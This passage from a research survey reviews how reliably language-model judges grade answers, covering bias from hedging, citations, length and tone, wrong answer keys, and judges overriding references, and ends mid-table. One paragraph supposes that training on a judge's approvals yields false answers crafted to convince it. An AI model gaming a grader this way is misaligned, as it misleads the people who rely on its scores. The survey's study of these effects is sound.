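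Judges are also generous when they give marks on a scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) had 12 judges separately rate a preferred and a rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts. On a scale from 1 to 10, the preferred responses nearly always received high marks, often above 8, but some judges also gave the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B rated the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same mark in 42.5%. Ratings also varied between repeats. Over ten repeats of each rating, even the most consistent judges gave their own most frequent mark only 70 to 80% of the time.

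Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses seem strong when a judge sees them in isolation. Their data cover all kinds of requests, and a rejected response may well deserve a 7, so the bunching of marks doesn't prove that judges accept falsehoods. But it does mean a high mark carries little information. They got finer scores by averaging all possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. This separates answers that look almost equally good to the judge, but it doesn't give the judge facts it lacks.

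A judge can also be too harsh. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected a larger share of the correct solar-cell answers than it accepted of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers were four times as common as correct ones, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, and Claude put the accuracy of the answers at 23.0%, close to the true figure of 20.4%. Anyone who checked only this total would overestimate how well Claude graded individual answers.

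Claude was more lenient with one of the six systems, which wrote and ran database queries. It accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6 to 11% for the systems that searched text. The database errors included computing a mean instead of the median requested and using filters that let in the wrong kind of solar cell. Such mistakes can produce a number of about the right size, so the answer looks plausible. Claude was also lenient on questions about a single paper, where it accepted 35.0% of wrong answers. A paper on solar cells usually reports a record device alongside several weaker ones, so an answer that gives the efficiency of the wrong device is still believable.

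The two Qwen judges made a more damaging mistake by ranking the worst system first. That system answered from memory alone, and 4.2% of its answers were correct. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of its wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. A likely cause, at least for Qwen3-14B, is that the answers matched its parametric knowledge, since it had written them itself.

### Confident and hedged wording

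*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER to test how phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" affect judges' verdicts. The researchers took answers that humans had already marked, had GPT-4o insert expressions of certainty or doubt, and checked the results by hand. The insertions didn't change whether an answer was correct, so any change in the verdict came from the wording.

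Judges generally accepted fewer correct answers when the answers were hedged. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were stated plainly and 73.7% when they were hedged. For Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more of the hedged answers. Expressions of confidence did not help either. GPT-4o accepted 91.2% of the correct answers when they contained phrases such as "I am confident that", slightly fewer than when they were stated plainly. Three groups of human graders each saw one version of 100 answers (plain, hedged or confident), and the groups were about equally accurate.

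These judges had a reference answer in view, so they could have ignored the hedges and compared the facts. In a separate test, judges compared pairs of answers without a reference. Llama 3 8B chose the correct answer 77.0% of the time when both were plain, but 46.8% of the time when the correct one was hedged. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 93.3% to 88.3%.

*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) gives reason to doubt part of this. Datta and Baitalik wrote plain and hedged versions of correct and incorrect answers to 320 short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and a mix of Hindi and English, and the judge again saw a reference answer. In a small pilot, their judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 95% of the plain correct answers but only 60% of the hedged ones. Some of the hedged sentences, especially in Hindi, were unnatural or ambiguous. After Datta and Baitalik rewrote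 them, the judge accepted more than 99.8% of both kinds. The type of hedge may matter too. Some of EMBER's hedges were heavy, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict grader could take as a refusal to answer. Datta and Baitalik used light ones such as "I think".

In pairwise grading, however, the judge still strongly preferred plain answers to hedged ones. When both answers were correct, it chose the plain one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and called the other four a tie. When a hedged correct answer faced a plain incorrect one, it chose the correct answer 1,277 times. Wording therefore affected the choice almost only when both answers were correct, and preferring the plainer of two correct answers is reasonable. The preference becomes a problem on questions beyond the judge's knowledge, which neither study examined separately. A judge that cannot tell whether 1907 or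 1911 is right may treat the two answers as equal and choose "1907" over "I think 1911".

### Citations and apparent authority

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested whether judges choose wrong answers that look authoritative. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and had a model add invented studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers but not the right ones. In a second test, the wrong answers sounded certain and the right ones tentative. A third test used mathematics problems, with the wrong solutions professionally formatted and the right ones in plain text. The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer.

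| Judge | Confident wording | Professional layout | Invented authority | Invented authority, with a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 97.6% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 91.2% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

The experiment does not hold correctness fixed, because only wrong answers carry the citations, and it does not include a test in which both answers are plain. The confidence column is a rough baseline, since those questions also come from TruthfulQA. Claude got almost all of them right, so it presumably knew the facts, and the invented citations probably caused most of its drop to 78.8%.

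Warning the judge about false authority helped all three models. Asking a judge to review its own verdict for bias helped less. Claude corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes when asked to review them, and 62 when warned. When the review failed, Claude typically noted that the source was invented and the claim false, but still found no bias in its verdict because the answer was relevant to the question. It had the knowledge it needed but had graded something other than truth. A warning can correct that mistake, but it cannot help a judge determine which of two unfamiliar claims is true.

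*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found the opposite reaction to citations in typed decision models, which return only a probability for each possible verdict. The typical one avoided whichever answer had a citation. The paper tested eight of these models and seven language models that explain their verdicts. It added invented citations to otherwise unchanged answers, sometimes to the better answer of a pair and sometimes to the worse. The typical typed decision model picked the better answer 66% of the time without a citation, 81% with one on the worse answer, and 41% with one on the better answer. A citation on the better answer also changed the verdicts of judges from 2026 that explain their verdicts.

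Both results may be right. Yin and colleagues had appeals to authority added to factual claims, where citing a source seems natural. Lukassen and colleagues attached citations to answers on topics as varied as code and role play, and they concede that some of the sources were implausible. A judge may be right to distrust an implausible source, so only a test with real citations could show whether the distrust is a bias.

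### Length and detail

Length should not affect a verdict on correctness. Thakur and colleagues told their human graders to accept a correct answer with unnecessary words, as long as the additions were not wrong. Early judges were known for favouring long answers, and small ones still do. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless filler text to answers and measured a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. The answer's language can matter too. *BabelJudge* (2026) found that longer but redundant answers fooled the small judge Qwen2.5-7B at a rate of 0.075 in English and 0.250 in Hindi.

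Many current judges are biased against padding. Lukassen and colleagues padded one of two answers that both reached the correct result. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, but all five judges from 2026 penalised it, and sometimes rejected the clearer answer once it was padded. Earlier tests, including the original version of this one, had padded only the worse answer. A judge that penalises padding looks perfectly robust in such a test because its bias favours the right verdict.

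"The library opened on 3 May 1907 with a gift from a mill owner" cannot be more probable than "The library opened in 1907", because each added detail could be false. But the longer sentence may look to a reader like the work of someone who has seen the records. These padding tests don't measure that effect, because they add filler rather than detail. The test by Yin and colleagues comes closer, but its invented studies and institutions combine detail with apparent authority.

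### Style

Emotional tone had the largest effect of any cue that Lukassen and colleagues tested. They took pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions, one clearer than the other, and rewrote one of the two in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When they rewrote the clearer answer, the typical typed decision model's accuracy dropped from 99% to 42%. Judges from 2026 that write explanations were also affected, and their bias was no weaker than that of judges from 2024.

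The judges here were choosing the better of two correct answers, so none of them accepted a falsehood. A fearful explanation of a physics problem may well be less clear, and Lukassen and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effect of fearfulness from that of clarity without rewrites that preserve clarity. In the layout test by Yin and colleagues, where the formatted answers were wrong, even the weakest judge chose correctly 91% of the time. A judge can check mathematics from the page, so fine typesetting is unlikely to mislead it.

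### Text that is familiar to the judge

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier research in which judges recognised and favoured their own answers. It also summarises later work that linked this preference to familiar text, and not only to the model's own family. Text is familiar to a model if the model can easily predict it, as it usually can with its own writing. If familiarity explains the preference, a judge could also favour a rival model's answer that reads like its own.

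A judge may accept its own false answer because the phrasing is familiar or because it holds the same false belief, so comparing its own answers with other models' answers cannot separate the two effects. A clean test would have several models phrase the same true and false claims. The solar-cell experiment partly controls for phrasing because Qwen3-14B wrote the answers for all six systems, so the phrasing should have been about equally familiar to it. Yet as a judge, it accepted 67.9% of the wrong answers written from memory and 45.7% of wrong answers overall, which suggests that shared beliefs mattered more than phrasing.

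Judges seem to favour their own answers less when they have a reference answer for comparison. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports no significant sign of this preference in judges that had one.

### Cues matter most when the judge is unsure

Typed decision models return a probability with each verdict, so Lukassen and colleagues could compare how often the cues reversed verdicts at different levels of confidence. Excluding tone and citations on the better answer, the cues reversed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. The odds of a reversal roughly halved with each extra 0.1 of confidence. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), the study that first assembled these tests, similarly found that biases were weaker on questions with definite answers than on general requests where the two responses were close in quality.

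Most of these experiments gave judges questions they could answer, or answers that differed in quality for reasons unrelated to facts. So the results probably understate how much the way an answer is written affects a judge that cannot tell whether a claim is true. Tone and citations on the better answer reversed even confident verdicts, so a judge's stated confidence does not protect against those two cues.

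### True claims that look wrong

A judge that relies on plausibility will also reject true claims that look implausible. Suppose one in ten implausible-looking claims is true. A judge that rejects them all is right 90% of the time, but its verdicts don't help distinguish the true claims from the false ones.

Claude made this kind of error when it rejected 30.7% of the correct solar-cell answers. Han and colleagues attribute this to the judge being unable to verify statistics drawn from hundreds of papers. The two-option format made the problem worse, because the judge had to give the same mark to answers it believed were false and answers it could not confirm. On questions about trends and comparisons between materials, Claude's kappa was no higher than 0.09.

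The way a claim is written can produce the same error. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) paired both true and false claims with both real and invented citations. The seven models they tested responded to claims rather than grading answers, and another model, given the correct labels, marked each response as hallucinated or not. All seven models did worse when a true claim came with an invented citation. The error rate rose from 18% to 37% for GPT 5.4 mini and from 32% to 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Real citations also made six models do worse. The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference.

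For false claims, the effect varied by model. An invented citation made GPT 5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B less likely to accept a false claim. These three seem to have become more suspicious of any claim with a citation, true or false. A judge that reacts this way accepts fewer false claims but rejects more true ones, so a test that uses only false claims will show an improvement.

### How far plausibility tracks truth

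People who rely on reference-free judges can still reply that plausible claims are usually true, because models learn from mostly accurate text and careless writing often accompanies careless thought. Some evidence supports them. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with neither background knowledge nor a reference answer in its prompt reached a balanced accuracy of 0.645, clearly better than guessing, and 0.852 when the prompt supplied the relevant knowledge. Claude's approvals in the solar-cell test were also quite informative, even though it could hardly have known most of the answers.

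Plausibility is the most reliable guide to truth on common topics, where many independent pages have shaped the judge's beliefs, and on answers that nobody has selected for seeming plausible. Wrong answers that were not selected this way often contain a contradiction or a number that is too large or too small, which the judge can notice.

A language model judge is least reliable on rare facts, such as whether a library dates from 1907 or 1911. It can only choose between the two dates by how the answers are written, and an answer with the wrong date can be just as well written.

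A judge that shares common misconceptions can approve false answers more often than true ones. If it accepts 40% of the true answers and 60% of the false ones, and 70% of all answers are true, an approved answer is true only 61% of the time, which makes it less reliable than an answer picked at random. The strongest judges now seem to recognize the familiar misconceptions, as Claude's 99% on the confidence test suggests, though TruthfulQA has been public for years and its questions may be in the training data. Misconceptions that no benchmark has collected are harder to find, because a model that has learned them will not flag them.

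Plausibility also fails as a guide to truth when answers are selected to convince the judge. Training a model on the judge's approvals can have this effect even if nobody intends to deceive. In the example where approval raised the chance that an answer was true from 70% to 75%, the judge accepted 90% of the true answers and 70% of the false ones. If the false answers became convincing enough that the judge accepted 90% of those too, an approved answer would have a 70% chance of being true, so approval would add no information.

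## Judging against a reference answer

A judge that has a reference answer only has to compare two answers, so it can reject 1907 as a town library's opening date even if it never learned the correct date. The comparison still takes some knowledge, because the judge may have to recognise that Leningrad and St Petersburg are the same city, or that half an hour is 30 minutes. But a model is far more likely to have learned facts like these than the opening date of a small library.

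The verdict matches the truth only if the reference is correct, if it covers every acceptable answer, and if the judge follows it. Researchers have found failures of all three kinds.

### The parts of the prompt

*Reference-Guided Verdict* uses a short prompt that gives the model the role of an impartial judge, along with a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. The judge must decide whether the candidate answer is correct by comparing it with the reference, and reply "True" or "False" with a brief explanation.

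OpenAI wrote a longer prompt for SimpleQA, its benchmark of short factual questions. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes this prompt as the de facto standard for grading short answers. The prompt calls the reference the "gold target" and allows three grades, correct, incorrect and not attempted, with examples of each and rules for awkward cases. A hedged answer is correct if it contains the target and nothing that contradicts it. An answer may leave out details in the target that the question didn't ask for, and misspelt names do not matter. Numbers need to match only to the precision of the target, so if the target is "120k" citations, an answer of "124k" passes and "113k" fails.

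Suppose the reference for the library question is "1911". These rules lead to the following grades.

| Candidate answer | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1911. | Correct | Matches the reference |
| I think it was 1911, but I'd have to check. | Correct | The prompt permits hedging |
| It opened in 1907. | Incorrect | Contradicts the reference |
| It was either 1907 or 1911. | Incorrect | Offers a wrong year as well as the right one |
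| It opened early in the twentieth century. | Not attempted | Neither contains nor contradicts the year |
| It opened in 1911 with a gift from a mill owner. | Correct | Contains the year and does not contradict it |

The last answer passes whether or not the mill owner existed. The reference covers only the year, so the judge can't use it to check the claim about the gift.

### Early tests

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced this set-up in 2023, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had noticed that GPT-4 approved wrong answers to mathematics questions, even questions it could solve on its own. They compared three prompts on 10 such questions, with 20 verdicts for each prompt. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct 14 times. It made this error 6 times when they told it to reason step by step before grading, often because it repeated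 the candidate's mistake in its own working. It made the error 3 times when they had it solve the problem separately and then gave it that solution as a reference.

The test covered just twenty verdicts, and the reference contained only what GPT-4 had worked out itself. The test therefore shows that a reference can stop a judge from repeating a candidate's error, but not that it can make up for knowledge the judge lacks.

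*Reference-Guided Verdict* used reference answers from outside the judge. Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B each answered 100 questions from each of TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and HotpotQA (whose questions require combining facts). The three models and three graduate students then graded all the answers. Cohen's kappa between the models' majority vote and the students' majority vote ranged from 0.72 to 0.79 on TruthfulQA, from 0.79 to 0.96 on TriviaQA and from 0.88 to 0.96 on HotpotQA.

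Single judges did nearly as well. Even Mistral 7B, a small model with little knowledge by current standards, reached 0.79 to 0.89 on TriviaQA. The models could also grade answers to questions they had themselves answered wrongly, as one would expect if the task has become comparing an answer with the reference.

But the students, like the annotators in *No Free Labels*, also saw the reference answers, so the kappas would stay just as high if some references were false. Some of the kappas also depend on very few wrong answers. On HotpotQA, the students marked 96 of Llama's 100 answers as correct, so Llama's kappa of 0.88 depends heavily on how the judges graded the other four.

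Small changes to the prompt also affected the results. When the researchers repeated the TruthfulQA test on Mistral's answers with a prompt that let the judges reply freely, kappa for the majority vote was 0.66. It was 0.79 with a prompt that allowed only "True" or "False".

### When the answer key is wrong

A judge that always follows its reference answers reproduces their mistakes, and widely used benchmarks contain many. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had people re-check questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer key, unclear wording or more than one right option. Krumdick and colleagues had to correct over a third of the MT-Bench references they used.

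Expert benchmarks are harder to check because few people can verify the answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be at the limit of human knowledge. In 2025 the AI research organisation FutureHouse compared the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions with the published literature, and estimated that published evidence directly contradicts about 29% of them. The benchmark's organisers then arranged their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, which found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Disagreement does not prove that an answer is wrong, but even 18% is a large share of an answer key that graders treat as correct.

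The way such benchmarks are made can raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam rejected submitted questions that leading models could answer, and a model that gives the true answer to a question with a wrong key appears to have failed. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and the models correctly answer 76 of the other 95. The filter removes those 76 and keeps 19 sound questions, along with all 5 that have wrong keys, unless a model happens to make the same mistake as the key. Wrong keys then make up 5 of the 24 remaining questions, or about 21%.

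If the judge follows every reference and a share e of the references are wrong, a candidate model that answers everything correctly scores only 1 − e, which is 82% if e is 18%. At that error rate, a model that is right 60% of the time scores about 49%, and one that is right 50% of the time scores 41%. The two models stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to about 8.

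This calculation assumes that wrong answers never match wrong references, but they sometimes do, especially if one model wrote the references and a related model is the candidate. The candidate then gets credit for sharing a mistake, and the ranking of the models can change. Wrong references also matter more as models improve. An 18% error rate in the references hardly affects the comparison when most models score 20%, but when the best models approach 80%, much of the remaining difference between them may come from chance results on the questions with wrong references.

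References can also go out of date. For example, an answer key written before the 2026 football World Cup final names the previous champions, so a judge that follows the key will now reject the correct answer.

### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

A true reference can still lead the judge to reject true answers. If a film has three writers and the reference names only one, the judge will reject an answer that correctly names another.

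Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how often this happens. They sampled 998 answers from EVOUNA, a collection of answers from five question-answering systems, each labeled by whether it agrees with a list of references. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 of the sampled answers without seeing the references, and a third settled disagreements. About 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong.

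Agreement with a reference is strong evidence that a short answer is true, but disagreement is much weaker evidence that it is false. A true answer can fail to match because the reference list is incomplete, the reference is partly wrong or out of date, or the answer is worded in a way that a simple script cannot match.

A language model judge solves the problem of wording but not the other two. The table shows how several graders performed when Feng and colleagues tested them on these answers, with each grader scoring an answer between 0 and 1. The middle column gives the average score for incorrect answers, and the right-hand column gives how far below 1 correct answers scored on average.

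| Grader | Credit given to incorrect answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Answer contains a reference | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| Judge with references, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| Judge with references, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 |
| Judge with references and retrieved facts | 0.073 | 0.082 |

Exact match marks almost all correct answers wrong because chat models reply in whole sentences. The judge that marks answers only as correct or incorrect gives wrong answers hardly any credit, but it withholds about a fifth of the credit that correct answers deserve. Judges without a reference usually make the opposite error and give too much credit.

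The last row shows a grader that Feng and colleagues designed around this asymmetry. It normally accepts an answer that matches a reference. If there is no match, it checks a short note from Wikipedia before deciding. It withheld at most half as much credit from correct answers as the other judges did. But on answers that EVOUNA marks as correct, the plain correct-or-incorrect judge made fewer errors than the new grader. Feng and colleagues concede that when references are complete and current, it is hard to do better than matching answers against them.

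Their study also shows how incomplete references can do harm. A developer who wants a model to answer only when it is confident enough has to choose a rule that converts the model's stated confidence into a probability of being correct. Feng and colleagues chose such rules with exact-match labels, which had marked 42% of the correct answers as wrong in their pilot. Because the labels made the model look less accurate than it was, the chosen rules lowered its confidence too far. With a threshold of 0.8, using these rules instead of the model's raw confidence meant that 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 were accepted and only 7.8 more wrong ones were rejected. On a fresh set of questions, the overall loss was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

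### References for open-ended writing

The library question has one right answer, which a reference can state completely. A request for a poem, a summary or a legal opinion has many good responses, and the reference is only one of them, so a difference from it might be a fault or just a different choice.

In *GPBAM*, an example from legal education, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 32 models write complete opinions on 81 German public-law cases. Three judges scored each opinion from 0 to 100 against a reference solution that averages 7,080 words, and the researchers took the middle score. As a check, they also submitted the reference solutions, which scored 100, and solutions to the wrong cases, which scored 0.

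The check rules out a judge that rewards only legal-sounding prose. It does not test how the judges grade a sound opinion that reaches a different defensible conclusion. Human examiners also find this difficult. Zubaer and colleagues cite research in which many markers graded the same law answers on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average.

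A judge's prompt should therefore explain how to use the reference as well as include it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts for this purpose. Eleven open models, all weaker than GPT-4o, judged pairs of responses from five datasets, and GPT-4o wrote most of the references. The researchers counted a verdict as accurate if it matched human annotators' preference.

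Their main prompt, RefEval, describes the reference as effective and factually correct. It instructs the judge to check each response against the reference for factual errors, consider how closely each matches it, and discourage material that goes beyond it. The judge still has to decide which response follows the user's instruction better. With a second prompt, RefMatch, the judge decides only which response is more similar to the reference.

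| Prompt | Reference | Accuracy on all five datasets | Accuracy on misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt from earlier work | No | 72.3% | 61.7% |
| Improved prompt | No | 73.7% | 67.8% |
| Earlier prompt, little guidance on the reference | Yes | 74.0% | 66.3% |
| RefMatch | Yes | 77.7% | 74.1% |
| RefEval | Yes | 79.1% | 74.9% |

Adding a reference with little guidance barely raised accuracy. The same references raised it by another five points when the prompt explained how to use them. The improved prompt without a reference accounts for 1.4 points of the 6.8-point gain over the basic prompt, so the full gain somewhat overstates the benefit of the reference.

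The misleading pairs are the most relevant to judges that reward plausibility. In each pair, the worse response has an appealing tone or layout but departs from the instruction. RefEval helped most on these pairs and on a dataset with human-written references. It also raised the average agreement between two judges from 76.6% of verdicts without a reference to 81.4%.

Weak judges gained more than strong ones. Llama 3 8B went from 72.3% with the improved prompt to 77.5% with RefEval, whereas Llama 3.1 70B went from 85.6% to 85.9%. One judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, did slightly worse with the reference.

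The quality of the reference also mattered. On four of the datasets, Llama 3.1 70B scored 85.6% with references from GPT-4o, 83.4% with those from a weak seven-billion-parameter model, and 83.2% with none. Correcting the GPT-4o references by hand improved all four judges that Shi and colleagues tested by a further 1.6 to 1.9 points on the misleading pairs. Giving each judge five references from different models and taking a majority vote added less than a point.

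RefEval's instruction to discourage extra material helps when one response is padded, but it also takes credit away from a response that makes a good point missing from the reference. The accuracy figures measure agreement with people's preferences, not how often a reference helped the judge catch a false claim.

### When the judge disregards the reference

Everything so far assumes that the judge follows the reference. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing the right answer in the prompt with a wrong one. They drew 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions (real search queries), PopQA (facts about people and works), and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time.

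The researchers made two main kinds of swap. In a random swap, the new reference came from another question and matched the original only in general type, such as a person or a number. For instance, a question about the best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup got the reference "Joyce John II", who was not a footballer. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. They kept a plausible swap only if none of their 13 judges accepted it as true.

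For each question they then had two references, original and swapped, and two candidate answers, each agreeing with one of the references. The judge graded all four combinations. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the reference in the prompt, whatever the truth. With N questions, the judge grades 2N answers under each kind of reference, so

ACC = right verdicts / 2N

RPAG = ACC(original) − ACC(swapped)

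RPAG stands for "reference-polarity accuracy gap". A gap near zero means the judge compares answers about as well whether or not it has reason to think the reference is false.

The table gives the results for random swaps on SciQ, where the gaps were generally largest. The two right-hand columns show how each judge graded answers when the reference was false. A judge that always followed the reference would accept every answer that repeats the false reference and reject every true answer that contradicts it.

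| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepts answers that match the false reference | Accepts true answers that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 44.2% | 40% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.6% | 56.5% | 26% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30% | 58% |
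| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 18% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.0% | 45.7% | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47% | 77% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18% | 9% |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 93% | 76% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94% | 25% |

The last two columns show that GPT-4o rejected most answers of both kinds, so its fall from 98.5% to 49.8% reflects a more regular pattern than guessing. It behaved roughly as though an answer had to match the reference and also be true, which almost no answer could do when the reference was false.

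Other judges failed differently. Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 77% of the true answers that contradicted the reference, so it often ignored the reference and graded from its own knowledge. A judge that always did this would score zero with swapped references. The small reasoning version of Qwen 3 accepted most answers that were true or agreed with the reference. Whether an answer passes therefore depends on the judge, even with the same prompt and reference.

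Plausible swaps are closer to the mistakes in a real answer key, and they lowered scores less. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.1% to 77.1% on SciQ and by 8 to 13 points on the other three datasets.

### Why judges disregard it

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the judges' parametric knowledge, and three further tests support this explanation. First, when a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, they used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The gap almost disappeared, so the judges could follow an altered reference when it matched their own answer. Second, swapping in the name of a famous person caused larger gaps than swapping in an obscure one, presumably because the judge had enough information about the famous person to detect that the answer was wrong. Third, the gap was large for facts that never change and small for facts that change quickly, where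 a judge's parametric knowledge is likely to be weaker.

If a judge has no belief about the library's opening date, it will probably follow the reference. A judge is most likely to depart from the reference when it is confident in its own answer, even if that answer is out of date.

Instructions helped only a little. Lee and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to grade using only the gold target and to ignore its own knowledge, which reduced the gap on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Showing it examples with swapped references made no real difference. Asking it to reason before grading increased that gap to 66.2 points but reduced the gap for plausible swaps on all four datasets.

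The written reasoning shows GPT-4o overriding the reference with its own answer. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the swapped reference and the candidate answer named the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o noted that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate repeated the error and that the right answer was Shere Khan, and then marked the candidate as incorrect. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and GPT-4o had overridden the reference in all of them.

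They conclude that the weakness persists as models grow and describe it as a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their results support this for size alone. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap on SciQ with random swaps rises from 42.3 points for the smallest model to 49.3 for the middle one and 57.6 for the largest.

The conclusion does not fit GPT-5, whose gap never exceeds 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. It also does not fit the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B, whose gap on SciQ is 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Training a model to reason appears to help in a way that asking GPT-4o to explain itself does not. Size may matter as well, since reasoning reduced the gap of the four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 only from 44.3 to 40.0 points. Two Qwen pairs and GPT-5 are weak evidence for any general rule, but they show that not all judges share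 the weakness. The newest judge in the study is GPT-5, from August 2025, so anyone using a later model would need to repeat the test.

### Whether a judge should overrule the reference

GPT-4o was right about Mowgli's enemy. Lee and colleagues still count its verdict as an error because they define correctness in this task as agreement with the reference answer. They argue that a judge should follow its instructions even when it would have answered differently. Some people who run benchmarks might prefer a judge that detects incorrect reference answers.

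Predictability is a strong argument for having a judge always follow the reference. All the judge's errors of this kind then come from the reference, and anyone who finds a mistake in it can correct it and recalculate every score. If a judge overrules the reference when its confidence is high, the scores also depend on the facts that judge has learned. Two laboratories that use different judges could then publish different scores for the same answers, and neither could easily find out why.

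A reference is also most useful where the judge's knowledge is poor or out of date. A judge that relies on old training data in which Argentina are the football world champions would overrule a newer reference and reject the right answer. Some datasets contain deliberately false answers to test whether a model can work from the text it is given.

The argument for letting a judge overrule the reference answer is that real answer keys contain errors. In the test by Krumdick and colleagues, GPT-4o overruled a false reference about annuities and accepted a correct answer that a judge following the reference would have rejected.

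Whether a judge makes fewer errors by following the reference answer or overruling it depends on whether the judge or the reference is more reliable. Suppose 5% of the references are wrong, the judge knows the right answer 90% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. Among 1,000 questions, the judge would be right and the reference wrong on 45, and the reverse would be true on 95. If the judge overruled the reference whenever they disagreed, it would correct 45 errors and introduce 95.

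More generally, let q be the judge's accuracy and e the share of wrong references. Overruling repairs more questions than it spoils if

eq > (1 − e)(1 − q)

which simplifies to q > 1 − e. The judge has to be more accurate than the key. A strong model might meet this condition on a carelessly written set of school science questions. It is much less likely to do so on obscure facts, and a judge cannot meet it on questions beyond its knowledge unless the key is very poor. The independence assumption also flatters the judge somewhat, because questions that confuse the people who write keys are likely to confuse models too.

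The grader by Feng and colleagues rarely rechecks an answer that matches the reference, because only about 4% of such answers are wrong. It looks for further evidence mainly when an answer doesn't match, because about 30% of those answers are right. It also relies on retrieved text before its own memory, so others can check the text it used.

The judge could also grade by the reference and separately flag any reference it judges to be false. In the example with 1,000 questions, it would flag 145, and 50 of those would have a wrong reference. A person could find every wrong reference by checking only the flagged questions, provided the judge and the reference never made the same mistake. The SimpleQA prompt doesn't allow such flags because it requires the judge to return a single letter.

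## Asking the judge to answer first, to abstain or to vote

Most answers that people want graded come without a reference answer. A developer can still have the judge answer the question before grading, let it decline to grade, or take the majority verdict of several judges. None of these methods brings in outside evidence, so at best they make better use of what the models have already learned.

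### Answering before grading

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 judges use their own answers as references. The judge first answers the question with step-by-step reasoning. A second prompt gives it the question, the candidate answer and its own earlier answer, labelled "reference answer". This prompt instructs the judge to solve the question again, compare the result with both earlier answers, and mark the candidate correct or incorrect. Three models, most of them smaller than the judges, supplied the candidate answers. The largest question set had 1,400 questions from MMLU Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

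The table shows five of the judges on MMLU Pro. The F1 columns come from ordinary judging without a reference, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are correct and the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

| Judge | F1, judge's own answer correct | F1, judge's own answer incorrect | Excess of "correct" verdicts | Correlation, no reference | Correlation, self-written reference |
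|---|---|---|---|---|---|
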